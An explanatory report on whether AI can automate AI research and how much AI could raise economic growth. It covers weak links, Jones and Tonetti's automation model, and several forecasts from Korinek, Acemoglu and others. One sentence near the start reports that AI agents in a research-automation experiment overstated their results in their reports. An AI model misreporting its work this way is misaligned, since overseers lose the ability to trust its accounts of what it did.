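The share of software research that AI can do, fS, is easier to study directly than βS. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Anthropic researchers compiled a more detailed list of 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, but according to Tadepalli they published only totals.

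Controlled experiments show that AI still can't do some important research tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best result was only 15 percent of the human method's gain. The agents also overstated their results in their reports.

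Kirgis and colleagues tested less clearly defined research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. A related article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, where agents do better.

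These experiments suggest that fS was still well below one for the models tested. They covered only one training method and two papers, so they cannot show how far below, and newer models may do better. They also provide almost no evidence about βS, which concerns how much harder each discovery is than the last. An agent that made the first discovery might soon run out of good ideas, and one that failed might still find later discoveries easy. To measure βS, researchers would have to let agents make a long series of discoveries and track how much effort each one took.

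### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Data from OpenAI suggest that AI progress has recently accelerated. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

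If AI-driven research caused this acceleration, the loop may already be strong, but the acceleration alone doesn't show that because it could happen with any value of βS. When λ is one, seven times the research effort initially produces software progress seven times as fast. βS determines how quickly the faster pace fades, and less than a year of data is too little to measure that. Estimating βS would also require knowing how much OpenAI's research effort and training compute had grown.

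Another explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. When it succeeded, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, much of the sudden improvement came from this backlog of research and chips.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes AI systems useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

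Capability scores have accelerated too, but again not necessarily because AI was doing the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that progress at Anthropic did the same in late 2025. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain OpenAI's acceleration, which coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's may have had the same cause, arriving later.

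If a backlog or a new training method caused the acceleration, progress should stop speeding up once companies have exploited it. If AI has taken over software research and βS is below one, progress should keep speeding up even without more staff or chips. Companies are still adding both, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the figures for research spending and training compute that Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish.

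## Why fast progress in some tasks raises output slowly

AI is getting cheaper far faster than the economy is growing. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test had been falling about 13-fold a year. A dollar therefore buys about 13 times as much of that performance as it did a year earlier, a 1,200 percent increase, while US output grows about 2 percent a year. By this measure, the progress-output gap is almost 1,200 percentage points.

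*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the price decline at five- to tenfold a year, and cites other estimates that range from about threefold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Even a threefold decline is about a hundred times as fast as economic growth.

The usual explanation for the gap is weak links, meaning essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. Michael Kremer built a model around this idea in 1993, inspired partly by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

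### The ceiling on gains from one task

Suppose an economy consists of two equally important tasks, A and B, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5. If A and B also stand for the amount of each task relative to the start, output is

Y = 200 / (1/A + 1/B),

which starts at 100. AI does task A, and the amount it can do rises 13-fold every year. Task B never improves.

| Year | Amount of task A | Output | Growth in output | Share of spending on A |
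|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 13 | 185.7 | 86% | 7% |
| 2 | 169 | 198.8 | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2,197 | 199.9 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Limit | infinite | 200 | 0% | 0% |

AI improves as fast in year three as in year one, but by year three output has almost stopped growing. Once A is abundant, 1/A is close to zero and only B limits output.

The last column shows why. Over any short period, output growth is the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. In the first year, the amount of A rises 13-fold but its price falls 49-fold, because one more unit of something so plentiful is worth very little, so spending shifts to B. The work that improves least therefore takes up a growing share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

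The tasks AI does now account for much less than half of all spending. If they make up 1 percent of the economy and σ is 0.5, a 13-fold improvement raises output by 0.93 percent and an infinite one by 1.01 percent. Nearly all the possible gain comes in the first year. After that, AI can add much to growth only by taking over other tasks.

Computers have followed a similar path. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence for a σ below one, because the share fell even though computers were taking on new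 tasks, which alone would have raised it.

The same thing can happen within a job. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, so software that reads scans can make their other work more valuable.

### Infinite software

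Jones uses software to show how low the ceiling can be. Software is about 2 percent of US output, and an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti derive the general formula. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The result depends heavily on σ:

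| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of output) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The "2 percent richer" example therefore assumes a σ of 0.5, but Jones's other figures seem to rest on a lower value. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, quotes a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and output rises by 19 percent. The calculation assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of economic inputs, so the result matches a σ of 0.2. At that value, infinite software would raise output by only half a percent.

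The assumption that "nothing else changes" also matters, because it means everyone stays in their old job. Suppose σ is 0.3, cognitive and physical work each account for a third of output, and both pay the same wage. Infinite cognitive work then raises output by 19 percent if the former cognitive workers do nothing, but by 48 percent if they all move into physical work and do it as well as the existing workers.

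This explains much of the contrast with Erdil and Besiroglu, who calculated that output could become 32 times as large if only 10 percent of tasks required humans. They assumed all workers could move into those tasks. If no workers moved, output would become only 3.2 times as large with the same σ of one third.

Weak links also make productivity losses affect output more than equal gains do. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) cites a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1 percent of output. A tenfold productivity gain in those tasks raises output by less than 1 percent, but a tenfold loss immediately cuts it by 68 percent. The 68 percent figure again implies a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the same loss would cut output by about 8 percent.

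### How much past growth came from automation

If AI must keep taking over new tasks to sustain growth, a natural place to start is how quickly earlier machines did so. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation. Jones and Tonetti try to measure that process. The figures below come from their 29 March 2026 version, though they released a later one on 23 November.

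Their model has a fixed list of tasks, and σ between tasks is 0.3. Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

amount of task i = (machine productivity at i) × Kᵢ + (human productivity at i) × Lᵢ.

New technology adds better ways of doing old tasks, and firms use whichever is cheapest. For example, farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

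A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. The two costs are equal at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti show that

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement),

where the baseline is human improvement plus growth from all other sources.

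Official statistics give TFP growth, which averaged 1.2 percent a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023, and the capital share, which averaged 35 percent. They don't measure how fast machines improved. Jones and Tonetti infer this from the effect of automation on labour productivity, which rises when machines take over some tasks and workers concentrate on the rest.

Suppose firms automate 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks then adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 percentage points to the annual growth of labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. This adjusted productivity grew by only 2.3 percent a year, so the baseline was at most −0.1 percent. Machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the TFP growth in the data.

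This reasoning requires that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution has refined human walking and vision over millions of years, but not human chess. If firms automated tasks that needed little labour, workers would become less concentrated in the remaining tasks, and more of the growth would count as part of the baseline.

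### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

The 1.7 percent is the weakest part of the calculation. There are no official statistics on automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. All the tasks already existed in 1950, and people could in principle do them. For private business as a whole, the automated share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

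Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after some early year, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. By 2023, the capital share in private business would have fallen to almost zero instead of reaching 42 percent, and at least 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened. This is another case of Baumol's cost disease, because machines would have become so good at their old tasks that further improvement hardly mattered.

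| Sector | Automation stops in | Human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 points a year | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

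The last two columns give lower bounds. Industries whose automation stops in 1987 lose less, partly because the losses have less time to build up. The computer industry also had an unusually high baseline.

The 87 percent figure falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. It is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate. If the true rate is half as high, the lower bound on machines' lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation drove growth. In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast without new tasks to do, though inventors would presumably have had less reason to improve them.

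If the finding is even roughly right, an economy that stopped automating tasks would not keep growing at 2 percent a year. If AI is how firms will automate tasks from now on, baseline growth without AI could be much lower than 2 percent. Jones considers it possible that earlier inventions such as electricity and semiconductors only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same.

### Two simulated futures

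To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. Better ideas improve machines, firms then automate more tasks in both production and research, and this produces more ideas. They simulate two cases that they regard as extremes.

In the first scenario, machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

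In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines' productivity has grown 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and reaches a singularity shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are not forecasts.

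The long-run outcome depends on the last few percent of tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes in both cases. If 3 percent of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Yet in the slower case, these two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. In a third version, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth in the slower case climbs very gradually towards 19 percent a year. That figure depends heavily on the assumed feedback strength of 0.95, where one is the threshold for explosive growth. A strength of 0.90 would give 9 percent.

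The simulations have changed from version to version. In January, the 2060 gain in the main simulation was 19 percent instead of 13. In a talk in May, Jones showed growth reaching 13 percent a year by 2040 in the faster case, up from just under 10 percent in the March version. The slow start appears in every version, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

Jones's outlook is less cautious than the slower simulation alone would suggest. In the published essay, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, and that AI will probably change the economy profoundly over several decades. Jones finished the essay before taking leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic from 30 June 2026.

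### Slow steps in research

Weak links can also hold back the research meant to remove them. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 paper in which Benjamin Jones argues that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development.

The formula for infinite software also applies to research if s is the share of research spending that goes to the tasks AI does. If s is one half and σ is 0.5, infinitely productive AI only doubles research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, this eventually yields 25 percent more ideas.

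The tenfold boost used in earlier examples would be much harder to achieve. AI would have to be infinitely productive at tasks that account for 90 percent of research spending if σ is 0.5, or 99.5 percent if σ is 0.3. The requirement is lower if researchers can move to the tasks AI cannot do. In that case, if people did all the work to begin with, spread evenly across tasks, automating 68 percent of tasks would be enough with σ at 0.5, or 80 percent with σ at 0.3.

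More people cannot always speed up the remaining tasks, though. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of clinical trials and regulatory review. Even if AI did all the laboratory work instantly, the drug would still take six years, so development would be at most 1.7 times as fast. AI could also increase the number of useful drugs by choosing better candidates, so fewer trials fail. Companies could run more trials at once, but they would need more patients and more money.

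Some of these steps are easier to change than others. A government can shorten a review, and AI may learn to do what Charles Jones describes as the human part of research, such as deciding which hypothesis to test. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign of whether the treatment works. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will probably advance less than the digital parts by 2030, and that this will create strong incentives to get past the physical bottlenecks.

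### The race between automation and weak links

A weak link stops being one when a machine that improves quickly takes it over. Jones and Tonetti's equations can be used to work out how fast this would have to happen. If capital's share of income stays constant and the baseline is close to zero, then

growth of output per person = x / (1 − σ),

where x is again the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent, the number of tasks left to people halves about every 41 years. The next table shows how quickly it would have to halve to sustain faster growth.

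| Growth of output per person | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 17 years | 20 years | 28 years |
| 10% a year | 9 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| 30% a year | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |

The disputed values of σ change the automation rate needed for explosive growth by less than a factor of two, but even the slowest of these rates is about nine times the historical one. So σ matters most for how much AI can add to output while it is confined to some tasks, and the speed of automation determines how long that limit lasts.

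Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes their disagreement largely to weak links. Most of the optimists' replies are about speed. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), attributes the slow growth in Jones's simulations to the low σ, but argues that σ will stop mattering once machines can do the work that now holds output back. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Any weak links left after 2030 would then mostly be things like energy, not human labour.

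Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades, people will probably still do some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Their historical data provide little evidence about recent AI because they end between 2017 and 2023. But Bayesian Investor's main evidence is METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and those cover software, so the claim that physical work will follow the same trend is a forecast. Driving is a discouraging precedent because, as Jones notes, self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

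Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Software research might meet that condition. Tadepalli estimated that AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human work in AI research every 131 days, far faster than any rate in the table. Nobody has shown anything similar for the economy as a whole.

Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly give elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because firms in the studies could also respond by automating more tasks. But the studies cover machines built for particular jobs, and AI that acts as a general worker might be different.

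Part of that objection again concerns speed. The model already lets machines replace people perfectly within any task they can do, so a worker-like AI would differ only in being able to do many more tasks. The other part concerns σ, which depends on whether firms can redesign products to avoid the scarce human step. For example, a company short of human tax advisers might sell software that needs no adviser. If AI makes such redesign easy, σ could be higher in future than in the historical data, and AI could add more to output before it had automated everything.

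In simulations with Epoch AI's GATE model, growth reaches double digits well before automation is complete, which suggests that weak links need not keep growth low until then. For that to happen soon, AI would have to take over a large share of tasks quickly. Moll and Imas think growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. With σ at 0.3, even 5 percent growth would require firms to automate human tasks about twice as fast as they have since 1950.

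Past rates may be a poor guide if automation comes in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one automated chain. If AI can do steps one and three but not two, a person has to take over for step two. Once AI can do step two as well, all three can run without a handover. A small improvement in AI can then raise productivity a lot, after a long period in which better AI seemed to make little difference.

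The size of such jumps depends on how much work people will still have to do, which is poorly known. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that existing estimates for office work come from studies of how people spend their time now, which do not measure the minimum human work a job requires. For example, a lawyer who now spends half the day reading documents might need to read all of them, a few or none.

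## How much growth AI adds in published scenarios

Forecasters have to assume how much work AI will take over, even though nobody has measured it. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 that let readers change the number used for each assumption. The paper comes from the institute of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Many other forecasters use similar inputs, so the scenarios are a convenient baseline for comparing their forecasts.

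### Three scenarios for 2030

The model divides the economy into tasks, such as reviewing contracts. It counts each contract review separately, because a firm may use AI for some reviews and not for others. Four inputs describe AI:

- The affected share is the fraction of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, that AI affects at all.
- The usage share is the fraction of that work that people actually do with AI.
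- The gain per task is how much AI raises productivity when someone uses it.
- The automation share is the fraction of the AI work that AI does outright instead of helping a worker.

The scenarios also vary how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates.

Korinek and colleagues put the affected share in mid-2026 at 14 percent, judging by what people use Claude for at work. They set the usage share at 10 percent, so AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The usage share is a rough guess. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but they used it on few tasks and only some of the time. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

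| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Usage share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Output above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
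| Output growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| AI-baseline delta over the past year | 0.4 points | 3.4 points | 13.4 points |
| Average delta since 2024 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 4.7 points |

Growth without AI is 2 percent a year in every case. The last row matters for comparisons with other forecasts, most of which are averages over a decade. The scenarios start from nearly the same place in 2026 and hardly diverge before 2028, so growth in the final year is much faster than the average.

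Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and think that current data cannot rule out any of them.

### From tasks to output

To a first approximation, the TFP gain is the product of the labour share of income and three of the inputs:

TFP gain = labour share × affected share × usage share × gain per task.

The gain per task is in natural logarithms here, so 57 percent becomes 0.45. For the substantial scenario,

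0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3.2 percent. The automation share does not appear, because productivity depends on how much cheaper the work becomes, whether AI does all of it or only helps.

Output rises by 8.3 percent, far more than TFP, and unlike TFP it depends on the automation share. When AI takes over a task, capital replaces labour in that task, so firms need more data centres and other equipment. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than without AI, which accounts for about 5 of the 8.3 percentage points. If AI helped workers but automated nothing, output in the same model would be just 4.6 percent above the no-AI path. Two forecasters who agree about productivity can therefore differ by almost a factor of two on how much AI raises GDP.

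The result also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3 percent. They concede that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less than this, but argue that companies can finance computing on world markets and build it within a year or two. Output in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the no-AI path if the supply response were 1 percent instead of 3, and 43 percent above it if capital were unlimited at an unchanged return.

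Little of the extra output in the extreme scenario reaches workers. Total labour income is 0.5 percent higher than without AI, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent.

The paper stops at 2030, partly because it leaves out robots, so it does not show how long the deltas last. But the affected share cannot exceed 62 percent (all cognitive work), and the usage share cannot exceed 100 percent. Once both shares reach their limits, only further gains per task can add to growth, and physical work is the weak link that limits their effect. With σ at 0.5, even infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise TFP to only about 2.6 times its no-AI path. The gains from adoption are therefore a level effect, although the transition could take decades.

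### Why research contributes so little by 2030

AI also speeds up research in the model, but this barely affects the results. Korinek and colleagues give the growth gap as

Δ ln g = λ Δ ln R − β Δ ln A,

where Δ means the difference between the economy with AI and the one without. This is the semi-endogenous equation, g = νR^λ/A^β, in logarithms. They set λ to one and β to 2.86, which is the usual estimate of 3.1 converted to the paper's units.

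The economy spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so research effort rises only as much as output does. In the extreme scenario, output is 32.4 percent higher in 2030, which makes Δ ln R equal to 0.28. If research stayed at that level relative to the no-AI path, the stock of ideas would eventually be

0.28 / 2.86 = 0.098,

or about 10 percent, larger. By 2030, it is only 0.6 percent larger. Most of the increase in research is recent by then, and even a permanent increase closes only about 5 percent of the remaining distance each year. Ideas grow by 2.0 percent in the final year instead of 1.7 percent, a tiny part of the 13.4-point delta.

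The research effect is small here mainly because research effort cannot grow much faster than GDP. Automating research could have a larger effect. If AI multiplied research effort by ten in mid-2026, instead of raising it by a third over several years, the same equation with the same β would give about 36 percent more ideas by the start of 2030.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, new ideas do not make AI better or help it automate more tasks. Any benefit from AI improving itself has to be included by hand in the assumed gain per task. The model therefore cannot produce the singularities in earlier models of automated research, and they call their estimate of the research effect a probable lower bound. Some other omissions could make the scenarios too optimistic. For example, the model leaves out financial crises and recessions caused by laid-off workers cutting their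 spending.

### Acemoglu's calculation and its critics

The method of multiplying shares by gains comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024), which applies Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about how savings in one activity affect the whole economy. If an activity accounts for 2 percent of GDP and its costs fall by 10 percent, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer inputs, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

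Acemoglu's estimate for the United States over ten years has four steps:

1. AI could do or assist with 20 percent of labour tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
3. AI cuts labour costs in these tasks by 27 percent, the average from two experiments. Since labour is only part of the cost, total costs fall by 14.4 percent.
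4. TFP therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent, or about 0.06 percentage points a year.

The often-quoted 0.07 points a year comes from the 0.71 percent in an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper. Including the investment that follows, he expects GDP to rise by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade, or at most 1.56 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, where success is easy to measure. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, AI mostly has to learn by imitating people. If 27 percent of the exposed tasks are hard and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the TFP gain falls to 0.53 percent. AI Frontiers contrasts this with Korinek's view that difficulty is a continuum and that AI will manage harder tasks as it improves, in which case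 the hard tasks would only delay the gains.

Another objection, made in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that Acemoglu's main estimate includes only task automation and help for workers, two of the four channels by which AI could raise productivity in his framework. It omits improvements in tasks that machines already do and the creation of new tasks. Acemoglu also sets aside faster scientific progress because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Some of the omitted effects could be harmful, because new uses of AI include manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. In one very speculative calculation, AI raises GDP by 2 percent but leaves people 0.72 percent worse off.

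The theorem itself introduces less error than these inputs. It is exact only for small changes, but in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues it gives a TFP gain of 15.5 percent, not far above the 13.4 percent in the full solution.

The gain per task is less certain. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Both imply that AI affects work accounting for 18 to 20 percent of wages. But experiments find that AI makes people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. As a result, Acemoglu's estimate is 0.06 percentage points of growth a year, and the usage-based estimate is about 16 times as high, at 0.7 to 1.2 points.

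The speed-up explains only part of that difference. Doing a task in a tenth of the time saves 90 percent of the labour, only about three times the saving Acemoglu assumes. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, TFP would rise by 2.2 percent over ten years, or about 0.2 points a year. To reach 0.7 points, people would also have to use AI for far more than 23 percent of the exposed tasks.

Neither set of speed-ups is a good guide to the average task in 2030. People use Claude where it helps most, so usage data probably exaggerate the typical gain. The experiments behind the 27 percent figure date from 2023 or earlier, and one of them tested ChatGPT-3.5, which is far behind current systems. Korinek and colleagues stay close to the experiments, assuming that AI makes work 1.35 to 1.57 times as productive in mid-2026. In logarithms, that gain is about a quarter of an estimate from conversations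 with Claude. Only the extreme scenario goes beyond the experimental range, reaching 2.2 times by 2030.

### Other forecasts with similar inputs

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's formula but gets a larger effect. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, puts the exposed share at 40 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 20. Both figures come from the same ratings of how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counts only tasks of which AI could do at least 90 percent, whereas Arnon also includes those of which it could do 50 to 90 percent.

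Arnon also projects the timing of AI's effect from how personal computers, the internet and other technologies spread. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and a peak of 0.2 in 2032. The effect falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s as firms run out of profitable new uses. Just under 0.04 points is permanent, because industries that use a lot of AI tend to have faster TFP growth and become a larger part of the economy. This lasting gain is questionable because, with weak links, spending shifts towards the work that improves least, which would lower growth.

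Cunningham summarises several other forecasts:

- Aghion and Bunel, whose version of Acemoglu's formula gives 0.68 points a year, also compare AI with earlier technologies. They get 0.8 points if it resembles computers and 1.3 if it resembles electricity.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points to American TFP growth. It assumed 30 percent cost savings and allowed for spending to shift towards slowly improving industries.
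- The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 points to labour productivity growth for ten years. Those ten years begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI.

According to Conversable Economist, the OECD estimated in 2026 that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to labour productivity growth in large rich economies if firms adopt it slowly. The gain could reach 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and can do more tasks.

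| Forecast | Affected share | Usage share | Gain or saving per task | Points added a year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.06 (TFP) | Temporary |
| Arnon | 40% | up to 23%, rising later | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 0.2 at peak (TFP) | Temporary, except 0.04 |
| OECD, 2024 | Varies by industry | Varies by scenario | 30% of cost | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | Temporary |
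| Aghion and Bunel | Own estimates | Own estimates | Own estimates | 0.68 (TFP) | Temporary unless AI automates research |
| Goldman Sachs | Up to a quarter of work replaced | Widespread | – | 1.5 (labour productivity) | Temporary |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60% | 100% | 30% | 1.7, plus 1.0 from faster innovation | 1.7 temporary, 1.0 lasting |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | 0.3 (GDP) | Mostly temporary |
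| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | 1.3 (GDP) | Mostly temporary |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | 4.7 (GDP) | Mostly temporary |

The figures for Korinek and colleagues are averages from 2024 to 2030. "Temporary" marks a level effect and "lasting" a growth effect.

The close agreement among some forecasts is weak evidence because they are not independent. Economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund also used Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements reported that AI would raise GDP by almost 30 percent in ten years, using a productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points a year taken from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and colleagues.

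### What economists and the public expect

Surveys ask people for an overall forecast instead of building one up from inputs. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast US growth, then forecast it again assuming rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

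| Median forecast of yearly growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. They most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to the time new technologies take to spread. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

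These forecasts are far below the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, even though AI in the survey's rapid scenario is more capable. Growth in the extreme scenario averages 6.7 percent a year from 2024 to 2030, about twice the economists' figure. The forecasts are lower partly because the survey specifies what AI can do but not how much people use it. The survey also doesn't cover growth between 2030 and 2044, so the forecasts in the table would not capture a burst of AI-driven growth in those years if adoption was complete by 2045.

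Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks (ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery), how widely people would use it, and how much time it would save. Instead of asking about growth, they ran the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question.

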